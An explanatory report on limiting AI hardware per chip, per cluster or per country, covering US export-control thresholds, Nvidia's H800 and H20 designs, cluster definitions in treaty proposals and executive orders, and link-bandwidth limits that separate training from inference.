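# Per-chip, per-cluster or national limits on AI hardware

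## What is limited, and the levels at which a limit can apply

Limits on AI hardware are rules about the machines that developers use to train and run AI models. These machines consist mainly of AI chips (processors designed for the arithmetic that AI models need, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C), the memory beside them, and the links between chips. A joint limit caps several properties of this hardware at once, such as speed, memory and power. It can apply to each chip, to each cluster of connected chips, or to all the hardware a country holds.

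Export-control authorities have to choose among these levels now. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports, states in its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that it aims to restrict China's access to technology for modernising its military. Drafters of an agreement between the United States and China would face the same choice, though no such agreement is close. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI risks and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). In November the two presidents agreed on human control of major military decisions, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Neither agreement caps chips. Researchers are already working on the problem because, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025)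 argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, states may refuse to restrain themselves if they cannot trust others to do the same. A limit that nobody can check is therefore of little use to a drafter, even if it would work well if everyone obeyed it.

### What each property does

An AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights. The first stage of training, pre-training, sets them using a large body of text or other data. Inference means using the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Training and inference both consist of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions.

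Computing speed is the rate at which a chip performs those operations, in FLOP/s. It determines how long a given amount of arithmetic takes.

Memory size determines how much of a model fits on one chip. NVIDIA lists 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory for its H100. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, so eleven H100s are needed just to store them. Inference needs more memory for a working record of the text being processed. Training needs much more, because the chips must also store a gradient for every weight (the direction in which to correct it) and the running averages used to calculate the size of each correction.

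Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its memory. The H100's is 3.35 terabytes per second. Suppose its 80 gigabytes of memory are filled with 40 billion weights at 16 bits each. To produce one token (a word or part of a word) for one user, the chip must read every weight once, which takes about 24 milliseconds. The arithmetic, roughly two operations per weight, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond, so the chip would spend nearly all its time reading weights. Operators make better use of each pass over the weights by serving many users at once, and each pass in training likewise processes thousands of tokens. So bandwidth tends to constrain inference first, and arithmetic speed tends to constrain training first. But *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that higher bandwidth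 also helps developers train larger models and use memory-intensive designs.

Interconnect carries data between chips. The H100's fast links move 900 gigabytes per second, compared with 128 for its general-purpose connection. No single chip can train a large model in a useful time, so the links determine whether a thousand chips can work together effectively to train one.

The power available to an operator limits how many chips it can run at once. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Ten thousand H100s would thus need about 14 megawatts. A fixed cap on power allows more computing over time, because each new generation of chips performs more operations per watt.

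### Traffic in pre-training and in inference

Training and use differ most in their demands on the links between chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) used Llama 3.1 405B as an example. They divided the hardware into pods of 128 H100s, with fast links inside each pod, and asked how much data must cross a pod's boundary.

In the most common form of large-scale pre-training, each pod holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. It must then send out its gradients, one for each of the 405 billion weights, and receive the average across all pods, or the copies would diverge. That is about 810 gigabytes in each direction. Meta's run made this exchange every 6.2 seconds, a rate that requires 131 gigabytes per second each way for the pod.

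During inference, each pod processes its own queries, and only text crosses the pod's boundary. A token from this model's vocabulary takes at most 17 bits. At the speeds Meta has published, a pod would take in about 40,000 tokens, or at most 85 kilobytes, per second. The gap between the two is a factor of about 1.5 million.

Scher and Thiergart offer these numbers as an illustration, and several things narrow the gap. Developers can compress gradients and exchange them less often. With Scher and Thiergart's allowance for both, training needs only about 150 times as much traffic as inference. Images and video contain far more data than text, so inference that produces them needs more traffic. And if developers came to spend most of their training computation on using models to generate training data for other models, much of training would look like inference from outside the pod. The low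 figure also applies only between pods. Inside a pod, a model spread over many chips needs fast links for both training and inference.

A limit on links would make use of this gap. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave an early description of the idea, which is to leave communication unrestricted within a pre-authorised set of chips while sharply slowing communication with chips outside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no quantitative analysis in the literature of what bandwidth limit would block frontier training without hindering legitimate scientific computing.

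### How to count computing speed

US export controls measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP: dense operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers. A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The bit length is there because most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, and without a correction a maker could change a chip's score by quoting a different format. For the H100 at 16 bits,

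TPP = 990 × 16 = 15,840.

At 8 bits the speed roughly doubles, the bit length halves, and the result is the same to within rounding.

TPP is calculated from a chip's dense performance, which for the H100 is about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. NVIDIA's specifications list 1,979 trillion, marked with an asterisk. That figure assumes the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero, so multiplying it by 16 would overstate the chip's TPP by a factor of two.

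An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, so dividing a chip's TPP by 15,840 gives its H100-equivalents. Epoch AI instead compares chips by their speed at dense 8-bit operations. This usually changes the ratio little, but a chip that runs 8-bit operations no faster than 16-bit ones scores only half as high as it does by TPP.

Both measures count only arithmetic speed. NVIDIA sells a variant of the same chip, the H100 NVL, that has slower arithmetic but better memory (94 gigabytes at 3.9 terabytes per second). It counts as about 0.84 H100-equivalents, though it may well be the better chip for some inference work. This is the basic reason to cap several properties together.

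### The three levels

The amount of property k in chip i is xₖ(i), where k can be speed, memory size or any other property the rule covers. The caps on property k are Aₖ for a chip, Bₖ for a cluster and Tₖ for a country.

| Level | What the rule bounds, for every property k | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | xₖ(i) ≤ Aₖ for every chip i | The number of chips, and how their owners connect them |
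| Cluster | Σ xₖ(i) over the chips in C ≤ Bₖ, for every cluster C | The number of clusters, and the mix of chips in each |
| Country | Σ xₖ(i) over all chips in the country ≤ Tₖ | The arrangement of the total: strong chips or weak, one site or many |

A company with 1,600 H100s would comply with a chip limit set at the H100's own specifications, and would still comply if it added another million. It would also comply with a cluster limit of 100 H100-equivalents if it kept the chips in separate groups of at most 100. It would exceed a national limit of 1,000 H100-equivalents wherever in the country it kept them. A cluster limit also loosely limits each chip in the cluster, and a national limit does the same for each cluster in the country, but limits on individual chips or clusters do not cap the national total.

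The chip is the easiest unit to define. A cluster limit has to specify which chips count as connected, for example those in the same building, those with links above a certain speed, or those working on the same task. The 2022 American definition of a supercomputer, quoted in KPMG (2022), adds up the computing capacity within a space of 41,600 cubic feet.

Interconnect also fits the notation badly. Speed, memory and power add up over chips, as does memory bandwidth, because each chip has its own memory. Link speeds can be added too, but the total means little because links within a pod and links out of it serve different purposes. A cluster rule on interconnect will more naturally cap the traffic across the cluster's boundary.

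US regulations already use sums of this kind. According to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces the regulations, exporters of AI chips must state the aggregate TPP of each item on a licence application, adding it up chip by chip, and must calculate it per country where a country has an allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, as it stood in February 2025, let a single buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s. That provision limited what one buyer could receive each year, whereas a national limit, as the table uses the term, caps a country's total stock, including chips it bought years ago or made itself.

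### Bans, licences and registration

The consequence of crossing a threshold depends on the type of rule. A ban makes hardware above the threshold unlawful. A licensing rule requires its owner or seller to get permission, while a registration rule requires the owner only to declare it and perhaps accept monitoring. The inequalities in the table describe bans. Under the other two types of rule, the same sums determine when the duty to get permission or register begins.

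Licensing rules can nearly forbid exports of a chip to one country while leaving exports of the same chip to another nearly free. The 2023 US rule set a presumption of denial for exports of controlled chips to China and some other countries and a presumption of approval for most other destinations. It also created an exception for certain chips that depends on notifying the agency. In January 2026 the agency moved some chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review. According to IAPS, a chip must fall below set values of both TPP and memory bandwidth to qualify, and a seller's exports of a model to China may not exceed half of that model's US sales. The rule therefore combines a joint limit on the chip with a cap on quantity, and exports that meet both still need a licence.

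Proposals for international agreements also mix the types. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) summarises a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, permit but monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and require registration of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. A registration threshold can be set this low because owners above it lose some privacy but keep their machines, whereas a ban at the same threshold would close nearly every AI data centre in the world.

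### Limits on hardware and limits on training runs

The draft's figure of 10²⁴ FLOP counts the total operations that go into one model, whereas FLOP/s measures how many operations the hardware can do in a second. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calls a limit on the first a FLOP cap and a limit on the second a hardware cap. A FLOP cap might allow each developer 10²¹ operations a month. A hardware cap of 5,000 trillion operations per second would let a developer own five H100s, or sixteen of the older A100s, and run them for as long as it liked.

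Most existing law on large models sets thresholds in total operations and imposes duties, rather than bans, above them. Rahman lists the main cases: the European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 requires transparency and incident reporting above 10²⁶ FLOP. The total is a proxy for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. Scher and Thiergart use this proxy because they think AI safety is too poorly understood to support a more direct rule.

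Time connects the two quantities:

total FLOP = rated FLOP/s × share of that speed achieved × seconds of running.

Sixteen H100s have a combined rating of about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. At full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and at a more realistic 40 per cent they would need five. Hardware limits therefore support limits on training, because a small enough cluster would take too long to complete a forbidden run on its own for the run to be worthwhile. Hardware limits are also easier to check, since an inspector needs to know only which chips exist and how their owners have connected them. Checking a limit on training means finding out what the chips have been doing, which Baker and colleagues break down into verifying the declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones.

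The support is only partial, because the formula applies to all the hardware used in a run, and a developer may own more than one cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a run split into parts that each obey a cluster limit but together exceed the training threshold. It recommends limits on links or cluster size only alongside mechanisms that track or limit total computation over time.

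## The case for limiting each chip

Inspectors need less information to enforce a limit on each chip than to enforce a cluster or national limit, which requires them to find the machines first. For a chip limit, they only have to establish what each model of chip can do, which the maker decided when designing it.

### Testing a chip

All chips sold as one model have the same rated speed, memory and links, so a test of one sample is good evidence about the rest. Officials may not need to test any, because the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the highest speed the maker claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip handles several number formats, the bureau counts the one with the highest total processing performance (TPP).

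Sellers normally want to advertise high speeds, but a limit gives chip makers a reason to quote low ones, so testing samples becomes more important. A test can show that a chip reaches a certain speed, but it cannot rule out a faster mode that the maker has switched off. The Bureau's 2022 rule addressed this for links by covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted transfer rate, so a software lock did not exempt a chip. An inspector could also open a sample and count its arithmetic units, since their number and clock speed determine its maximum speed.

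Even a per-chip limit needs careful definitions. The 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining them, and the Bureau replaced the measure with TPP after a commenter complained that the industry had no consistent definition. The rule must also define what counts as one chip. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, exporters must add up TPP across everything on a circuit board, so a maker can't avoid the limit by mounting several small chips side by side.

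A limit built into the chip also still holds after a smuggler moves the chip or a shell company resells it. US export controls have only part of this advantage, because Nvidia lawfully makes faster chips for other markets, and some of those can be smuggled or resold. In 2023 the US, worried about diversion through third countries, extended its chip controls from China and Macau to 43 more countries, by CSET's count. If every maker had to observe the same limit for every customer, the only faster chips left to smuggle would be those made before the limit.

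### A short list of factories

A chip limit can be enforced at the few places where chips are made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the supply chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make high-bandwidth memory. ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a secret factory for frontier AI chips is not feasible today because it would have to be too large and complex.

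They also argue that as dangerous AI comes to need less hardware, hidden sites become harder to find, since a small data centre looks much like any other building. Controls on production remain more effective because inspectors can still follow each new chip from the factory. That is a good argument for acting early in a chip's life, though their proposed system tracks every chip into a monitored facility. A limit on design alone requires less monitoring, because inspectors need to know only which designs the factories are making, not where the chips go.

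CSET notes that chip factories have no technology for screening a customer's design files against the US performance thresholds, and rely mainly on what the customer tells them. The 2023 rule gave them a cruder warning sign to investigate, a design with more than 50 billion transistors that will also use high-bandwidth memory. *The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced dies (the pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits) made by TSMC. Inspection is practical because one factory dominates, but someone still has to check who the customer is and what the design will do.

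### The US thresholds of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule was an unusual joint limit. The Bureau restricted a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored 4,800 or more on the speed measure that preceded TPP. A maker could therefore exempt a chip from the rule by getting it below either threshold, whereas a cap on each property would have required getting it below both.

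Nvidia slowed the connections on its H100, left the chip's arithmetic performance well above the 4,800 threshold, and sold the result in China as the H800. According to IFP, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek says it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. By October 2023 the Bureau had concluded that some chips outside its 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

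The agency then dropped the transfer test, kept 4,800 as a limit on speed alone, and added a measure called performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres.

The Bureau gave its reason in the Federal Register. Density was there to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match the restricted ones. For exports to China of chips designed or marketed for data centres, the 2023 thresholds were:

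| TPP of the chip | Outside the rule | Exporter must notify the agency first | Exporter needs a full licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | At any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Density below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | At any density |

Suppose a maker offers a small chip with a TPP of 4,000 on 200 square millimetres of silicon. The speed test alone would pass it, since 4,000 is below 4,800. Four of these chips together would slightly exceed one H100. But

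density = 4,000 ÷ 200 = 20,

which is more than three times 5.92, so the exporter needs a full licence. To take the same speed outside the rule altogether, the maker would have to spread it over more than 2,500 square millimetres. The largest die that current lithography machines can print in one exposure is about 860.

CSET explains that if the agency had simply lowered the speed limit to 1,600 instead, the rule would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and gaming chips that the government did not want to control. Density separates old designs from new ones because newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more arithmetic into each square millimetre. Makers also gain little by padding a chip to lower its density. Only logic dies made with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so adding cheap, older silicon or memory stacks beside the chip makes no difference.

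The density test does not apply to chips with a TPP below 1,600, however. Nvidia's L2, a small data-centre chip, performs 96.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, according to the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. That gives it a TPP of 1,544. Ten L2s, all exempt from the test, have nearly the arithmetic speed of one H100. They would be awkward to combine, since the L2 has no fast links and its general-purpose connection carries only 64 gigabytes per second. But this was Nvidia's design choice, as the 2023 rule no longer restricted links, and another maker could sell a chip of the same speed with better ones.

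### The H20, a chip built to a limit

The thresholds in the table almost determine the design of the fastest unrestricted single-die chip. A chip with a TPP above 2,400 is outside the rule only if its area exceeds 1,500 square millimetres, which is too big for one die. Just below 2,400, 750 square millimetres is enough. The fastest such chip therefore has a TPP slightly under 2,400 and a die close to the largest that anyone can print.

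Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of 2,368. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) reported on the H20, the L2 and the similar L20 within a month of the new thresholds, when Nvidia already had samples. It described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on speed and density. A chipmaker can approach such a line by disabling part of a large die, which lowers its speed without changing its area. The H20 has 41 per cent fewer processing cores than the top version of the H100, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*.

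Nvidia did not cut the properties that the rule left alone. The H20 figures below come from Tom's Hardware and Wccftech.

| Property | H100 | H20 | H20 as a share of H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit operations per second, trillions | 990 | 148 | 15% |
| High-bandwidth memory, gigabytes | 80 | 96 | 120% |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | 3.35 | 4.0 | 119% |
| Fast links to other chips, gigabytes per second | 900 | 900 | 100% |
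| Maximum power, watts | 700 | 400 | 57% |

Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia sold China chips with fast arithmetic and slow links, and a year later it offered chips with slow arithmetic and full-speed links.

The H20 did well at inference. Patel and colleagues put it more than 20 per cent ahead of the H100 at running language models, and its faster memory accounts for most of that lead. The H100 needs about 24 milliseconds to read the 40 billion weights in the earlier example once, while the H20 needs 20. The H20 takes about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token, so its slow arithmetic hardly matters to a single user.

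Arithmetic speed matters more as the operator serves more users in each pass over the weights, because each extra token adds arithmetic but no extra reading of the weights. Dividing arithmetic speed by memory bandwidth gives the number of tokens per pass above which arithmetic becomes the constraint, which is about 37 for the H20 and about 300 for the H100. These figures leave out the working record of each user's text, which adds memory traffic and favours the H20. Pre-training handles thousands of tokens per pass, far more than either figure, so the H20's speed falls towards 15 per cent of the H100's.

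The 2023 thresholds therefore did much of what the agency wanted, if the aim was to slow pre-training. But inference had become part of making models as well as using them. As IFP pointed out, developers now use it to generate training data and to do reinforcement learning, where a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the better ones. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the chip thresholds. Alternatively, the agency could restrict data-centre chips packaged with high-bandwidth memory it already controls when sold separately.

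Soon after IFP published, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it H20 exports breached the restrictions on supercomputers. Those restrictions concern the machine a buyer will build, so the government had used a rule about clusters to stop a chip that complied with the per-chip limits. A defender of chip limits can fairly answer that the per-chip rules lacked a cap that IFP's bandwidth threshold would have supplied.

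### Fixed limits and faster chips

A fixed chip limit becomes relatively stricter as the rest of the industry advances. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed in Nvidia's leading data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that pace, the ratio of the best chip's speed to a fixed cap grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Memory size and bandwidth took well over three years to double, so caps on them would tighten more slowly.

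An attraction of limiting each chip is that the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips can grow without anyone inspecting anything. Governments can also close the gap again by changing the threshold. Del Sozzo and colleagues put it at 23.6 times and calculated that recent policy changes could reduce it to 3.54 times. In January 2026, the United States opened the H200 to case-by-case licensing for China. That chip has over six times the processing power of the H20, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

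Ordinary products eventually reach a fixed threshold too, which is a drawback. The Bureau foresaw this for gaming chips, and exempted chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. The exemption sacrifices some of the simplicity that makes chip limits appealing, because testing a sample chip can't establish its intended use. CSET expects officials and lawyers to look at marketing material and at features such as a socket for high-speed connections, so they would have to judge the maker's intentions.

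### The objection from quantity

The main objection to per-chip limits is that they don't limit the number of chips. A buyer who is denied a fast chip can order any number of slower ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that the US rules of 2022 and 2023 are based on the assumption that buyers cannot reach equivalent computing power by combining weaker chips, but include no way to check this.

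Defenders of per-chip limits reply that using more chips takes more money, electricity and factory capacity. For example, it takes 6.7 H20s to match the arithmetic speed of one H100. At $12,000 each, the average IFP uses, they cost about $80,000, and they draw up to 2.7 kilowatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100. They also use nearly seven large dies instead of one, each with its own memory and packaging. The density test is designed to have this effect, since low density means more silicon for the same speed.

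Factory capacity may be the hardest of these to buy, because a rich government can pay more for chips and build power stations but cannot quickly build another TSMC. According to IFP, Nvidia could sell every chip it made in 2025 and was short of manufacturing capacity, so each H20 used capacity that could have gone to a better chip.

Buyers may still want very large quantities. In the order that prompted IFP's paper, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for about 1.3 million H20s, worth $16 billion. IFP called this more than six times the size of Colossus, a 200,000-chip cluster owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, but that compares numbers of chips. In arithmetic speed, which is the fairer comparison for pre-training, the whole order equals about 200,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus. In memory bandwidth, it equals nearly 1.6 million H100s. The defenders' reply therefore holds only for the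 properties that a limit caps. The Chinese buyers would have paid heavily for the number of H20s needed to make up for their slower arithmetic, but each H20 already had more bandwidth than an H100.

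## The case for limiting each cluster, or the links inside it

A limit on each cluster, unlike a limit on each chip, distinguishes a buyer of 16 H20s from a buyer of 16,000. Buyers may own chips of any speed, but they may not connect more than a set amount of hardware, or may do so only with permission or under supervision.

Supporters of cluster limits claim that the most dangerous AI models come from very large training runs, and such runs need many chips working together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) supports the second claim for current techniques, stating that fast connections are essential for training frontier models with them. If both claims are right, the connected set of chips is the natural thing to limit. One H100 working at 40 per cent of its rated speed would take about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a regulator loses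 little by letting anyone buy one.

### Small users

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction, has made the detailed proposal with the lowest threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the draft treaty whose thresholds Rahman summarises. The treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100-equivalents without supervision and require anything larger to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

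Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* compares this allowance to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. It also estimates that one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, so the allowance has the capacity of roughly 50 to 160 PCs.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. A limit on each chip can't spare small users, because it stops a hospital from buying one fast chip just as it stops a company from buying a million.

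The exemption for small users may not last, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, keeping the same protection would mean cutting the allowance from 16 H100-equivalents to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two, and less than 1 after three. Ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, so hobbyists could keep their machines partly because researchers would give up some of their freedom. Without those restrictions, either the threshold or the protection would probably shrink.

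Focusing on training is also not enough once somebody has trained a model that can do catastrophic harm, because the danger then comes from running it, and many separate small clusters can run copies. Scher and colleagues accept this and say that governments would then have to control inference too, which is one of their reasons for wanting to stop early.

### From 16 to 101,000 H100-equivalents

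Governments and researchers have chosen very different thresholds. The conversions below use the H100's dense 16-bit speed, or its TPP for the supercomputer definition.

| Rule or proposal | What it adds up | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "supercomputer" definition, 2022 | One system within 41,600 cubic feet | 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits | 404 | Licence needed for exports that will go into it |
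| Executive Order 14110, 2023 | Machines in one data centre, joined by links of over 100 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | Owner must report it |
| Rule proposed under the order, 2024 | Machines joined by links of over 300 Gbit/s | 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | Owner must report it |
| *A Narrow Path*, lower threshold | Processing speed | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | Licence |
| *A Narrow Path*, upper threshold | Processing speed | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,100 | Ban |
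| Aguirre, lower threshold | Processing speed | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | Licence |
| Aguirre, upper threshold | Processing speed | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | Ban |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | Chips that share a site, have fast links or work together | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |

Only two of the eight thresholds are outright bans. *A Narrow Path* is a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's limits come from his essay *Keep the Future Human*. Koopmanschap and Barten list both sets of figures as processing speeds, without distinguishing the speed of a whole site from the speed devoted to one AI system. If a limit applied only to each system, an operator could obey it on a site of any size by running many systems side by side.

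A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, so both versions of the supercomputer threshold come to a TPP of 6.4 million. That conversion makes the threshold look lower than it is for a real machine. The definition dates from a time when supercomputers mainly simulated weather and weapons, whereas AI chips put most of their silicon into arithmetic on short numbers. NVIDIA rates the H100 at only 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so it would take about 1,500 H100s to reach 100 petaflops at that precision.

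The other half of the test, the volume, is easy for an inspector with a floor plan to check. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that 41,600 cubic feet is 6,400 square feet of floor under racks six and a half feet high, and may include empty space between racks and adjacent floors. But the test measures how tightly an owner packs the machines, which is a poor guide to whether they can train a model together. Three of NVIDIA's GB200 racks, each with 72 chips and about 180 H100-equivalents, exceed the TPP threshold and fit in a corner of one room. An owner with older or slower hardware could spread the same total performance over several halls and connect them with optical cable.

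President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110 defined a cluster by network speed as well as location. The Commerce Department later proposed raising the speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2024) noted. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) covered machines "transitively connected" at that speed. If machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same cluster even with no cable between them. Without the word "transitively", an owner could have escaped the rule by connecting machines in a chain.

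The operations threshold was looser than it looks because the rule did not correct for the length of the numbers, although it did exclude the speed-up from skipping zeros. About 50,000 H100s would reach 10²⁰ operations per second if officials counted 8-bit arithmetic, but it would take about 101,000 if they counted 16-bit.

The duties would have been light. Each quarter, a company would have notified the Bureau of clusters it had acquired or planned to acquire within six months, and then answered questions. The Bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

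The range from 16 to 101,000 mostly reflects different purposes. At 40 per cent of rated speed, a cluster at the order's threshold would take 29 days to perform 10²⁶ operations, the order's reporting line for models. That threshold is fine for a government that wants to know who could train a frontier model, but useless for stopping them. If Aguirre's upper threshold applied to a whole cluster, a cluster at that threshold would take about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁷ operations, which the same proposal bans. The equivalent time for *A Narrow Path* is eight years.

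The MIRI figure is the most deliberate of these. Under assumptions that Scher and colleagues call "realistic but optimistic" (8-bit arithmetic at half the rated speed), 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the draft's threshold for monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, its threshold for a ban. They rejected a much lower number partly because authorities would struggle to find such small clusters. The shorter treaty text on the website of the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that 16 is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe, and Scher and colleagues say that negotiators might need to lower the limit back to eight.

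### What makes chips one cluster

The draft agreement uses the term "covered chip cluster" for any set of AI chips or networked cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they share a location, if their links between separate servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if somebody has networked them to run workloads together.

The location test covers hardware that its owner could connect at short notice. In one of the draft's examples, three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building count as 24 chips even if no cable joins them. Two such servers come to exactly 16 and stay outside the rule. An inspector can apply this test by counting chips. But it also covers unrelated owners who rent space in the same data centre, and it needs a definition of a shared location, since two buildings on one campus could count as one location or two.

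The bandwidth test covers chips in different buildings. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gbit/s because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so a few chips in people's homes would not count as a cluster just because they are online. The test adds up the bandwidth of separate links, so an owner cannot evade it by replacing one fast cable with thirty slow ones. It is still much harder to enforce than a limit on the number of chips, because a seller knows how many chips are in an order but not how the buyer will connect them. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) calls the restriction unenforceable at the time of sale.

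The last test, whether chips are working together, covers chips that train one model from separate sites over slow links. It comes closest to describing what the drafters fear, but an inspector can apply it only by learning what the chips are doing, and nobody is tracking that for unmonitored chips. In practice, it would give authorities a legal basis for acting on evidence from whistleblowers or intelligence agencies.

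A cluster has to meet only one of these tests, so each test widens the definition. The American definitions require a cluster to meet every test, so each one narrows the definition. The proposed reporting rule covered only clusters with both enough computing speed and fast enough links, so an owner could have avoided the rule by buying slower links, much as Nvidia avoided the 2022 chip rule with the H800.

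Read literally, the draft's phrase "any set of AI chips" could include unconnected chips on opposite sides of the world, which would make the three tests pointless. The article on consolidating chips makes the intention clearer. It lets smaller groups of chips stay unmonitored provided that their owners do not network them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. It also forbids parties from breaking up a cluster to get below the threshold. To catch people who assemble a cluster from loose chips, it relies on reasonable efforts to monitor sales.

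The original definition counts only computing speed. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other properties, such as high-bandwidth memory, matter in training, but judge them less important than operations per second. Counting speed also avoids a dispute over what an AI chip is. No sharp line separates AI chips from others, so the draft covers any chips that an owner could configure to train or run AI, once their combined speed passes the threshold.

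Limiting a cluster only by its arithmetic speed is reasonable for a rule about training, because extra memory does not help a cluster perform more operations. But it leaves a gap for chips like the H20. An owner could keep 107 H20s within the allowance. Together they would have the arithmetic speed of 16 H100s but eight times the memory (about 10,300 gigabytes against 1,280) and eight times the memory bandwidth, so they could hold far larger models and serve many more users. A 2026 version of the definition adds a memory criterion.

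### Slow links instead of small clusters

A strict limit on cluster size affects anyone who serves a large model to the public, since that takes many chips. A limit on links lets an owner build a site of any size if they divide the chips into pods that can each serve users but cannot train a model together.

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea as the "fixed set" in a 2024 RAND Corporation report on technical features that might exempt chips from US export controls. Manufacturers would build small groups of chips that communicate quickly with one another but are hard to network with chips outside the group. Like a limit on each chip, this restriction would stay with the hardware after a resale, but it cannot restrict chips that already exist.

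Scher and Thiergart proposed applying the restriction in the data centre instead of the factory, which operators could do by rearranging network equipment. Pods of around a hundred chips would hinder training, which developers usually spread over thousands of chips. Inference becomes more efficient in larger pods, but perhaps only up to about 128 chips. They wanted the links between pods to be slow enough that training would take something like 100 times longer than on the same chips with fast links, so a three-month run would last 25 years.

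*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* distinguishes a fixed pod from an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on the total bandwidth between them. A fixed pod is simpler to inspect. An adjustable cap would let regulators enlarge pods as the models in ordinary use outgrow them, but someone would need the power to change the cap, and an attacker would try to steal that power.

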